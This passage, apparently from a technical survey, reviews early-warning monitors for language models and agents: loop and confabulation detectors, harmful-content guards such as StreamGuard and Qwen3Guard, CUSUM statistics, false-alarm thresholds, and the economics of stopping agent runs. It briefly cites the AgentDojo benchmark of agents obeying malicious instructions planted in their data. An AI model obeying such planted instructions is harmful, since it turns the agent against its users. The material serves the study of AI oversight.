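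On Apertus, length alone doesn't seem to explain the early flags. More than a thousand tokens before a loop, the adapted probes already flagged a larger share of tokens than at any of the first 2,048 positions of sound responses. On Llama, the flagged share in sound responses reached the same level once the responses were long enough, so the early flags there may partly reflect length.

The study's length-only rule gives no early warning because it is applied only after the last token. A fairer baseline would raise an alarm at token *N*, with *N* set so that no more than 5 per cent of sound responses are that long. It would warn of every loop that begins after token *N*, using only the token count. De Negri and colleagues didn't include this rule among their baselines, so their results don't show how much the probes improve on counting tokens.

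The lead time also depends on where the annotator places the onset. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the first cycle. Suppose a model writes the same 60-token paragraph repeatedly, and the monitor raises its alarm 40 tokens into the first copy. By their definition, this is detection with a delay of 40 tokens. If the onset were the start of the second copy, where the repetition begins, the same alarm would be a warning with a lead time of 20 tokens.

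Lead times from different studies are therefore hard to compare. De Negri and colleagues cite a detector by Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) that gave 1,306 to 1,872 tokens of notice. But that study used a rule to mark the start of repetition, and its detector raised false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of sound responses. The longer notice doesn't mean that the detector would warn earlier than the PREWARN probes if both had the same false-alarm budget and the same onsets.

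### Other ways to credit an early alarm

Monitors for harmful content face the same timing problem, and researchers have scored them in several incompatible ways. According to De Negri and colleagues, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the share of a response that the monitor reads before stopping it. A monitor that stops a response after reading 20 per cent of it is late if the harmful text began after 5 per cent. For AI agents, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from the alarm to the end of a failed run. If a run lasts 50 turns and the alarm comes at turn 30, the lead is 20 turns whether the agent made the mistake that caused the failure at turn 10 or turn 40.

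Other evaluations time alarms against the first unsafe sentence. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a monitor that classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. The report's timing test counts an alarm as a hit only if it falls inside that sentence, and reports earlier alarms separately, without credit. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) counts any alarm up to the end of the sentence as on time. If the sentence runs from token 21 to token 40 and its first unsafe word is token 33, both tests accept an alarm at token 36, three tokens after the unsafe word.

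| First alarm | Qwen3Guard's rule | Kavumba and colleagues' rule | PREWARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 10 | No hit | On time | Warning, lead time 23 |
| Token 25 | Hit | On time | Warning, lead time 8 |
| Token 36 | Hit | On time | Detection, delay 3 |
| Token 50 | No hit | Late | Detection, delay 17 |

An alarm at token 36 is on time under Kavumba and colleagues' rule, although the user may already have read the unsafe word. They chose the end of the sentence as the deadline because their test data doesn't mark the exact unsafe token, and the start of the sentence is often harmless.

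StreamGuard is a monitor trained to forecast harmful content from a partly written response. For each prefix in the training data, its developers sampled 16 continuations, four from each of four models, and had a safety classifier score each completed response. StreamGuard is trained to predict the average score, so it learns to estimate V(*t*), the prefix's failure probability, where failure means harmful content. A phrase that usually leads to dangerous instructions can get a high score before any instruction appears.

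Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with the Qwen3Guard monitor on 813 unsafe responses. Both models in the table have eight billion parameters.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | On time, among responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 97.6% |

StreamGuard raises more on-time alarms, but apparently only because it flags more responses (last column). The same share of each monitor's alarms is on time, so the test doesn't show that learning to forecast makes alarms earlier. That would be hard to show with this data anyway, because the first sentence of the response is already unsafe in 91 per cent of the examples.

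All 813 responses are unsafe, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first token of every response would score 100 per cent. Kavumba and colleagues measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones, and the two monitors had similar rates, 4.5 and 4.6 per cent. When they trained a version of StreamGuard on the worst of the sampled continuations instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1 per cent, but false alarms rose to 6.8 per cent. Part of the gain in timing therefore came from raising more alarms overall.

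For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the exact unsafe tokens in 300 responses, and the evaluation compared the position of each monitor's first alarm with that of the first marked token. Qwen3Guard's alarms came systematically earlier. *NExT-Guard* calls these alarms premature and suggests that the monitor was reacting to keywords, whereas PREWARN would count them as warnings. Testing which interpretation is right also requires safe responses. If the monitor rarely raises alarms at similar phrases in those, its early alarms are useful forecasts; otherwise, it is probably reacting to keywords.

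Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, come closer to that comparison. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5 or 1 per cent of 1,703 safe validation responses, then tested it on the same 813 unsafe responses. The smallest Qwen3Guard monitor, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 84.7 per cent of the unsafe responses at the 5 per cent limit and 61.0 per cent at the 1 per cent limit. Kavumba and colleagues had found that it flagged 90.4 per cent with its default settings.

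With a 5 per cent false-alarm budget, the method of Zibakhsh and colleagues raised its first alarm inside the marked unsafe passage in 77.1 per cent of the responses. It flagged another 7.6 per cent before or after the passage, but the published figures don't separate the two. Their scoring thus controls false alarms, as PREWARN does, but gives no credit for an alarm raised before the passage.

### What a test on confabulation would need

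De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN only to repetition loops and left invented names and dates to future work. Their early-warning rates therefore don't measure how often a monitor could warn of a false birthday.

For confabulation, the protocol would need a window of only a few tokens, because a typical false passage is that short and many factual answers are shorter than the 256-token window. Annotators would then have to place each onset almost exactly.

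PREWARN also assumes one onset per response, which is a problem for long answers. In a biography with forty dates, an alarm shortly after the first false date might also be a warning of the second, so the evaluation needs a rule for matching alarms to errors. If nearly every biography contains an error, few sound responses would be left for setting the threshold. Itkin avoids the threshold problem by fixing the false-alarm rate per token instead of per response. But Itkin's evaluation counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, so it would penalize a monitor that warned of a false date before the model wrote it.

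## The trade-off between speed and false alarms

PREWARN limits the share of sound responses that set off an alarm, while Itkin limits the rate of false alarms per token. A 1 per cent limit is strict per response but loose per token, because a monitor that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm in a single answer.

### False alarms per token and per response

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm with probability *p* at each sound token, independently of the other tokens. A sound answer of *n* tokens then sets off at least one alarm with probability

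1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table shows this probability for the ten-token Noether sentence, for a 120-token answer (about the average length in RAGTruth), and for a response that reaches the 4,096-token limit used in the loop experiments.

| False-alarm rate per token | 10 tokens | 120 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 11% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 34% |
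| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 4.0% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per token, 70 per cent of correct 120-token answers trigger at least one false alarm. Reducing that share to 1 per cent requires a rate of about 0.01 per cent per token.

Real scores aren't independent. A monitor that flags one token often flags the next, so false alarms cluster in fewer responses than the formula predicts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence the rate per response can lie anywhere between *p* and *np*, capped at 100 per cent. For 120 tokens at 1 per cent each, the range is 1 to 100 per cent. An operator therefore can't work out from a per-token rate how many users will see a false alarm, and the only way to find out is to count alarms over whole responses.

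### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

*Quickest change detection* is a branch of statistics that studies how soon an alarm can follow a change in a stream of observations. Here the observations are a monitor's readings, one per token, and the change is the onset of the error. The *average run length*, γ, is the average number of sound tokens before a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per token means γ = 100. The *expected delay* is the average number of tokens from the onset of the error to the alarm. The aim is to minimise the expected delay for a given γ.

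A monitor that judges each token separately discards the evidence from earlier tokens. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a rule that E. S. Page published in 1954, and it keeps a running total instead:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + log[*p*₁(*x*ₜ)/*p*₀(*x*ₜ)])

*x*ₜ is the reading at token *t*, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of that reading in false text and sound text. A reading raises the total if it is more common in false text than in sound text, and lowers it if it is less common. The monitor keeps the total from dropping below zero, because otherwise a long stretch of sound text would build up a deficit and delay the next alarm. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

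Suppose a simple detector marks 60 per cent of false tokens as suspicious, but also 10 per cent of correct ones. Each marked token then adds log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the total, and each unmarked token adds log(0.4/0.9) = −0.81. With *h* = 3, CUSUM runs as follows on six tokens of the failing Noether answer.

| Token | Reading | Added | Total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | Ordinary | −0.81 | 0 |
| born | Suspicious | +1.79 | 1.79 |
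| on | Ordinary | −0.81 | 0.98 |
| **14** (onset) | Suspicious | +1.79 | 2.77 |
| April | Ordinary | −0.81 | 1.96 |
| 1885 | Suspicious | +1.79 | 3.75, alarm |

A monitor that reacted to every suspicious token would have raised a false alarm at "born". CUSUM avoids that false alarm, but its alarm comes two tokens after the onset, when the false date is already complete.

### Lorden's bound on the delay

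In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any such rule can be. When γ is large, approximately,

expected delay ≥ ln γ / *D*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings in false text and those in sound text. It equals the average amount that a false token adds to the total before any reset to zero. In the example it is 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.4 × (−0.81), or 0.75 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Limiting false alarms to one per 100 sound tokens takes ln 100 = 4.6 nats of evidence, so the average delay can't be much below six tokens. A single alarm can come sooner, as it did above. CUSUM reaches the bound as γ grows, provided it uses the correct probabilities.

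Because the bound depends on the logarithm of γ, making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. To limit them to 1 per cent of sound 120-token answers, γ must be about 12,000, which has a logarithm of 9.4 nats. This doubles the smallest possible delay to about 12 tokens, while false alarms become 120 times rarer.

The value of that exchange depends on how long the failure lasts. Six extra tokens hardly matter in a repetition loop of 3,000. The theory also assumes that the change is permanent, but a false date ends after three tokens, and the total then starts to fall. If it hasn't reached the threshold by then, the monitor will probably miss the error altogether.

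### Measured delays on RAGTruth

Itkin applied this theory to RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, 943 of which contain at least one false passage. The monitors received 33 numbers per token, describing the text, its support in the source document and the token probabilities. Itkin estimated *D* at about 3.5 nats, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens at γ = 100. A second estimation method gave a minimum of 1.6 tokens.

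The table shows the average delay in tokens for the errors each rule caught, with the share of errors caught in brackets. The two per-token rules compare each token's score with a threshold. The learned CUSUM adds up evidence from a small recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary.

| Rule | γ = 50 | γ = 100 | γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score per token | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
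| Nonlinear score per token | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Learned CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Lorden's bound | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At γ = 100 the learned CUSUM was 19.3 tokens faster than the linear rule. Itkin attributes 12.9 of those tokens to the nonlinear score, 4.5 to adding up evidence over time, and the remaining 1.9, which could be due to chance, to the network's use of earlier tokens. A textbook CUSUM that assumed a separate bell curve for each of the 33 numbers took about 41 tokens, because the assumption fits the data badly.

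These delays leave out the errors each rule missed, so a rule that catches only obvious errors can look fast. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is usually too long to interrupt a false passage, since about two thirds of the passages in this data are over by then.

The learned CUSUM caught more errors when the limit on false alarms was stricter, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. The scoring probably explains this, because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, and a stricter limit removes many of these premature alarms. For example, if 60 sound tokens come before an error and false alarms fall at random, at least one comes before the onset 70 per cent of the time at γ = 50, 45 per cent at γ = 100 and 26 per cent at γ = 200.

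Itkin describes γ = 100 as a tight limit, but it allows an average of 1.2 false alarms per sound 120-token answer. At that rate, some of the errors counted as caught may have been caught by chance. If 80 tokens remained from the onset to the end of the answer in the example above, a monitor that raised alarms at random, with probability 0.01 per token, would be credited with catching 30 per cent of such errors, with an average delay of about 34 tokens. The linear rule's results, 31 per cent and 30.8 tokens, are hardly better. The learned CUSUM's much shorter delay is harder to explain by chance. The random monitor's figures would change with the true positions of the errors, and a comparison with random alarms, like the one in PREWARN, would show how much of each result is due to chance.

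### Why recalibration and extra signals did not help

The learned score provides about 0.78 nats of evidence per false token, less than a quarter of the 3.5 nats that Itkin estimated for the 33 numbers together. Putting 0.78 into Lorden's formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining gap between 5.9 and the measured 11.5 tokens exists because the formula describes long waits, but the score changes so slowly from token to token that an alarm usually comes before the formula applies.

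Recalibrating the model's confidence can't close the gap. Doubling both the threshold and every amount added to the total produces the same alarms at the same tokens. Adjusting the scores unevenly to match the observed error rates increased the evidence per token by only 12 per cent.

Itkin also tried to train a better score. When the amounts added to the total roughly follow a bell curve, the evidence per token is

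*I* = 2*m*²/σ²

During training, Itkin penalized a large σ, the spread of the scores on sound tokens. The spread shrank, but so did *m*, which is half the gap between the average scores of false and sound tokens, and *m*/σ stayed at about 0.57. With a penalty for misses included, the average delay went from 55.4 to 54.9 tokens, a difference no larger than that between repeated training runs.

For answers written by one of the models, Itkin then had the model answer each prompt five more times and gave the monitor a measure of how far those answers contradicted each sentence. By one estimate, this new signal added 0.83 nats of information, but the delay, including the penalty for missed errors, went from 51.3 to 52.6 tokens, again a change within the noise.

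One explanation is that *D* counts every statistical difference between false and sound tokens, including differences in how widely the 33 numbers vary. A rule that adds up a single score responds mainly to a shift in the averages, and in the original numbers that shift amounted to only 0.40 nats. This kind of rule therefore can't realistically be expected to reach the floor of 1.3 tokens. Some of the unused information may be recoverable, since a rule that used the differences in variation caught 6.5 percentage points more errors than the best per-token classifier. Itkin suggests that hidden-state probes might provide a larger shift in the averages, but the study didn't test them.

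The estimated minimum delay of 1.3 tokens is also uncertain. Neighboring readings contain some of the same information, so the true minimum is probably longer. All the figures come from one dataset and cover only the first error in each answer. The learned CUSUM's delay looks more reliable, as it averaged 12.2 tokens across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

### How many alarms are right

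Precision is low when failures are rare. Suppose 3.2 per cent of 1,000 responses fail, the same rate as in the Apertus test set, and a monitor catches every failure with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags the 32 failing responses and 48 of the 968 sound ones, so only 40 per cent of its 80 alarms are correct. If 66 per cent of those correct alarms come before the onset, 21 of the 80 are advance warnings.

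In general, if a share π of responses fail, the monitor catches a share *R* of them and it flags a share *F* of the sound ones, then

precision = π*R* / [π*R* + (1 − π)*F*]

A stricter budget makes each alarm more trustworthy but gives fewer warnings. The next table applies this arithmetic to De Negri and colleagues' results for their frozen probe on Apertus, scaled to 1,000 responses with 32 loops. The false-alarm rates on the test set were slightly above the budgets, at 1.4, 5.6 and 10.7 per cent.

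| False-alarm budget | Loops caught | Caught before the onset | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Alarms that are advance warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 13 | 14 | 70% | 30% |
| 5% | 32 | 21 | 54 | 37% | 24% |
| 10% | 32 | 24 | 104 | 24% | 18% |

Almost every loop is caught at all three budgets, so someone who only wants to stop loops has little reason to go above 1 per cent. Moving from 1 to 5 per cent gives about eight more advance warnings but adds 41 false alarms, or about five for each extra warning. Moving from 5 to 10 per cent adds about 17 for each extra warning.

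Confabulation can be far more common than looping. In RAGTruth's test set, 35 per cent of answers contain a false passage. If a monitor caught only half of those answers and flagged 5 per cent of the sound ones, 84 per cent of the answers it flagged would contain a false passage, though it could still point to the wrong sentence in them.

### Waiting for several flags in a row

A *persistence rule* requires several consecutive flagged tokens before the monitor raises an alarm. If flags on sound tokens were independent and occurred 1 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of sound 120-token answers would contain at least one flag, but only about 1 per cent would contain two in a row. In practice, false flags come in runs. The correlation between the scores of neighboring sound tokens was 0.94 for Itkin's network, so a second flag often adds little new evidence.

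De Negri and colleagues tested loop monitors that raised an alarm after 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, resetting the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm budget at 5 per cent. Requiring longer runs eliminated isolated false flags, which allowed a lower threshold, so the monitors flagged more of the text before each loop. But the alarms came no earlier, because a monitor has to wait for the run to finish. On Mistral, the frozen probe's median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop's onset when one flag was enough and 114 tokens after it when 64 were required. The share of alarms before the onset stayed at 26 per cent.

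A persistence rule may never raise an alarm for a short factual error. The false Noether date has three tokens, so it can't produce a run of 16. Even a rule requiring two consecutive flags would miss it in the example above, because the ordinary reading at "April" separates the two suspicious ones. CUSUM catches it because one ordinary reading lowers the total without resetting it to zero.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

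A threshold chosen on a small set of sound responses may perform worse on new ones, just by chance. With 100 sound responses and a budget of 5 per cent, PREWARN's rule allows five alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use *conformal risk control*, which for *k* alarms among *n* sound responses requires

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05

This allows four alarms and keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over many possible sets of 100, but some sets will give a rate that is too high. To be 95 per cent confident that this particular threshold meets the limit, the operator can allow only one alarm, according to the method Gao uses.

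That method also requires a minimum number of sound responses. The strictest threshold it can set is the highest score among them. With *m* sound responses, the chance that all their scores fall below the level that only 5 per cent of such responses exceed is 0.95^*m*, which drops below 5 per cent only when *m* reaches 59. With fewer, no threshold can carry the guarantee. A false-alarm limit of 1 per cent requires 299 sound responses.

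Another approach keeps the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below α, however long the response becomes. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses this condition for random processes in general. The condition is stricter than a limit on the average run length, which allows false alarms to keep occurring as the text goes on. One way to meet it is to multiply the ratios *p*₁/*p*₀ from token to token, without CUSUM's reset to zero, and raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05, this threshold is 20. The product is about 19 after the six Noether tokens, so this rule raises no alarm where CUSUM did.

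Schirmer and colleagues compared single thresholds with sequential tests of this kind on solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 per cent of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26 per cent. A separate verifier model scored each step. The single thresholds raised alarms after about half of the solution, much sooner than the sequential tests, but they caught fewer of the wrong solutions. The study measured the delay from the start of the solution, not from the first wrong step.

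The test with the strongest guarantee, designed to limit false alarms at any response length, also exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions, both when the limit was 5 per cent and when it was 10 per cent. The guarantee depends on knowing the true ratios, which the researchers had to estimate from data. A version that used additional correct solutions to set its threshold stayed within the limit.

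The quality of the score mattered more than the method of setting the threshold. With false alarms limited to 30 per cent, monitors using the verifier caught more than 90 per cent of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those using Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

### Thresholds on new data

All these guarantees hold only if new responses resemble those used to set the threshold. On unseen kinds of prompt, the false-alarm rates of De Negri and colleagues' probes fell below 1 per cent, but the rate of an entropy-based monitor on Mistral rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. A change in the prompts can therefore make one monitor raise alarms too rarely and another too often.

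The frequency of failures can also change. Loops made up only 0.2 per cent of Apertus's responses to the unseen prompts. If the frozen probe's false-alarm rate had stayed at 5 per cent, about 4 per cent of its alarms would have been correct. The rate fell to 0.3 per cent, so the share of correct alarms was near 40 per cent, but an operator couldn't have counted on that drop in false alarms.

Gao tested whether hidden-state probes could support reliable alarms in four settings, none of which involves confabulation: recognizing high-stakes requests, predicting refusals, and predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its data (the AgentDojo benchmark) or fail at a task in a web browser. Gao set each threshold with 95 per cent confidence before the test. The table shows monitors that combined a probe with the visible text.

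| Task | Sound cases used to set the threshold | AUROC | Failures or target cases caught, 5% limit | False alarms in the test, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 20.0% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The browser monitor had a respectable AUROC, but certifying even a 10 per cent limit on the false-alarm rate takes 29 sound cases, and there were only 23. Gao's procedure therefore raised no alarms, and Gao doesn't count the lack of false alarms as a success.

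On AgentDojo, the monitors' false-alarm rates far exceeded the 10 per cent limit. The probe-only monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7 per cent). If the test cases had come from the same source as those used to set the threshold, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2 per cent. The two sets used different tasks, so the threshold probably didn't carry over. Another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but, with false alarms limited to 5 per cent, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions.

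Part of that contrast arises because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts by the agent but applied the false-alarm limit to cases of ten attempts each, where an alarm on any safe attempt makes the whole case count as a false alarm. If attempts are independent, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per attempt becomes 40 per cent per case. Gao found that the results varied sharply with the number of attempts per case. A system that runs each task only once would need a separate threshold and test. The 38 cases also fell short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance.

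Gao reserves the term *alarm-policy validity* for monitors that pass stricter checks. The threshold must come from independent cases and stay fixed, the false-alarm rate must hold on new data, the test must contain enough failures, and the evaluation must state the consequences of alarms and misses. None of the four settings met this standard, although in the first two the probe provided useful information beyond the visible text.

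Choosing a monitor by AUROC can also lead an operator to reject one that performs better at their false-alarm limit. Gao retrained the refusal monitor, optimising it only for false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent limit it caught 81 per cent of refusals instead of 78, and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt at the 5 per cent limit reduced the share caught from 72 to 57 per cent.

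## What acting on an alarm gains and costs

On Apertus, raising the false-alarm limit from 1 to 5 per cent added about five false alarms for each extra advance warning. Whether the extra warnings are worth the added false alarms depends on what the system does after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it triggers a quick search, but one that deletes a correct answer can do more harm than an error would have.

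### The stopping rule

Suppose the system can only stop a run or let it continue. Let *p* be the probability that the run will fail, *G* the gain from stopping a run that would have failed, and *C* the loss from stopping a run that would have succeeded. On average, stopping gains

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *G*)

If *C* is four times *G*, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. At *p* = 0.7 the run will probably fail, but stopping it still loses 0.5*G* on average (0.7 × *G* − 0.3 × 4*G*). The rule works only if *p* is the true probability of failure. A monitor that gives 0.85 to runs that fail 60 per cent of the time would stop too many of them, even if it ranked the runs perfectly.

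For an agent, *G* is mostly the compute that the rest of the run would have used, so it shrinks as the run goes on. Suppose every run takes 20 steps and a correct result is worth as much as 100 steps of compute. Stopping at the start saves 20 steps. If the run would have failed, nothing is lost, so *G* = 20. If it would have succeeded, the user loses a result worth 100 steps, so *C* = 100 − 20 = 80. Halfway through, *G* is 10, *C* is 90 and the threshold has risen to 0.9.

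The next table covers 100 such runs, half of which fail. The monitor checks each run once and is more accurate the later it checks.

| Steps completed at the check | Threshold | Failing runs stopped | Sound runs stopped | Share of stops that are right | Net gain, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 27 | 3 | 90% | 150 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 36 | 2 | 95% | 180 |
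| 15 | 0.95 | 45 | 1 | 98% | 130 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 49 | 0 | 100% | 49 |

The last check stops no good runs, but it can save only one step per run. The check halfway through has the greatest net benefit, even though it stops two good runs.

The rule compares stopping now with letting the run finish. If the monitor can check again a few steps later, waiting for that check can be better than stopping, even when *p* is slightly above the threshold. Stopping can therefore make sense only when *p* is at least *C*/(*C* + *G*).

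### How late the evidence comes

In real runs, strong evidence of failure often comes late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied five collections of conversations and agent runs, from customer support to household tasks in a text simulation. Three language models read each failed run in full and rated how relevant every turn was to the failure. Only 5 to 11 per cent of turns got a high rating, and the first such turn came, on average, 59 to 84 per cent of the way through the run. The models had the information that each run had failed, so their ratings don't show exactly when a live monitor could have detected the problem.

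Their monitor decides when to raise an alarm by maximizing

α × (reward for a correct verdict) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay)

An operator who raises α gets later but generally more accurate alarms, without retraining the monitor. On all five collections, the method achieved a better overall balance of accuracy and earliness than the alternatives. However, its reward treats a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad, which means *C* = *G* and a threshold of 0.5 in the stopping rule. An operator who loses four times as much from a false alarm as from a missed failure would need a different reward.

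*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the operator choose the forecast horizon, such as the next three steps or the whole rest of the run. A correct forecast of failure within three steps can save at most three steps. Longer horizons gave earlier alarms on all four agent benchmarks, but some longer horizons caught fewer failing runs on two of them. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the monitor caught 56 to 93 per cent of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Neither study tested what happens when a system acts on the alarms.

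### Several chances to stop

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that crafted items in a text game (TextCraft) or shopped on a simulated website (WebShop). After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe on the model's hidden state estimated the risk of failure, and the system stopped the run if the estimate exceeded that round's threshold.

A good run has to pass all six checks, so false alarms add up over the rounds, as they do over tokens. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for the whole run, such as keeping 90 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. They call this share recall, though the term usually means the share of failures caught. They tried 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted loss of good runs among the rounds and chose the one that saved the most tokens on validation data while keeping recall 2 percentage points above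 the target.

The table gives the percentage of all generated tokens saved at the 90 per cent target. The single check uses the best round for each model and environment.

| Environment and model | Single check | Six checks |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 |
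| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 |

Six checks saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much as one check. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to failures becoming predictable at different points. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe's AUROC was 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third, so the search could use strict early thresholds and looser later ones. Part of the advantage may also come from the caution built into each threshold, which could leave some of a single check's allowance unused.

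The early scores may be high, despite the late evidence that Baidya and colleagues found, because a probe can recognize before anything has gone wrong that the agent can't do the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that pooled scores mix task difficulty with the state of the run. This mixing hardly matters for saving compute, because the agent wastes tokens on a hopeless task whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. Ruan and colleagues estimated the savings by replaying recorded runs and didn't measure time or money.

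### Stopping on the agent's own estimate

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded full agent runs by five models. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked how much of its budget it still needed. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

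Most of these agents predicted failure late. In failed runs, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and their forecasts changed sharply only in the last fifth. Savings were largest on programming and warehouse-management tasks and near zero on a search task with very short runs.

Lin and colleagues report false stops per turn rather than per run. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly answered "impossible" on 2.2 per cent of the turns in successful runs. If those errors were independent, they would stop about a fifth of successful ten-turn runs. The measured loss of success is smaller, perhaps because many runs were shorter or because the errors clustered in a few of them. A live system would also spend tokens on the extra question at every turn, which the replay did not include in the run's token count.

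### The price of a solved task

Monitoring can cost more than it saves. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, express the balance as the cost per solved task, with the monitor relative to without it:

(1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*)

Monitoring lowers the cost per solved task only if *g* > *m* + *r*, where *g* is the share of the agent's costs that stopping avoids, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of those same costs, and *r* is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. This is the stopping rule applied to a whole set of runs, with each solved task valued at its average cost.

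The number of checks matters when the formula is applied to the results of Ruan and colleagues, with *r* = 0.1 and assuming that monitoring uses no tokens. For Llama on WebShop, six checks lower the tokens spent per success by about 16 per cent. The single check reduces total tokens by 2.8 per cent but raises the tokens spent per success by 8 per cent.

StopLoss uses five copies of a seven-billion-parameter model to read a coding agent's run. The copies read the last three steps of the run at step 5 and again every three steps after that. Liang and colleagues trained them on the final outcomes of earlier runs and compared them with large general-purpose models that read the same steps. The test tasks were programming issues from SWE-bench Verified and the more expensive SWE-bench Pro.

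| Tasks and agent | Monitor | Cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | +116.8% | 91.8% | 20.2% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | +34.7% | 95.7% | 32.3% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
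| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | −26.5% | 95.3% | 31.1% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.75 among steps at similar accumulated cost on the Verified tasks. But it avoided only 16 per cent of the agent's costs on those tasks and spent 45 per cent on monitoring, so using it lost money. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent running the agent on all 425 tasks.

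Stopping runs early can lower the cost per solved task and still lose solutions worth more than the money saved. In the first row, StopLoss saved about $1.55 in total and lost three of 306 solutions, so anyone who values a fixed bug at more than about 50 cents would have done better without it. On the Pro tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped about 40 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed. The operator paid about 45 per cent less but got 28 per cent fewer solutions.

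The best choice of monitor also depends on what a solution is worth. On the Pro tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, StopLoss has a lower cost per solution, but Claude Opus 5 keeps more of the successful runs. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 5 is the better monitor once a solution is worth more than about 1.7 times its average cost.

The threshold also didn't transfer well. StopLoss ranked failures about equally well on both sets of GPT-5.6 Luna runs, but the same threshold stopped 1 per cent of successful runs on Verified and 28 per cent on Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs on Pro gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

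### Starting again after an alarm

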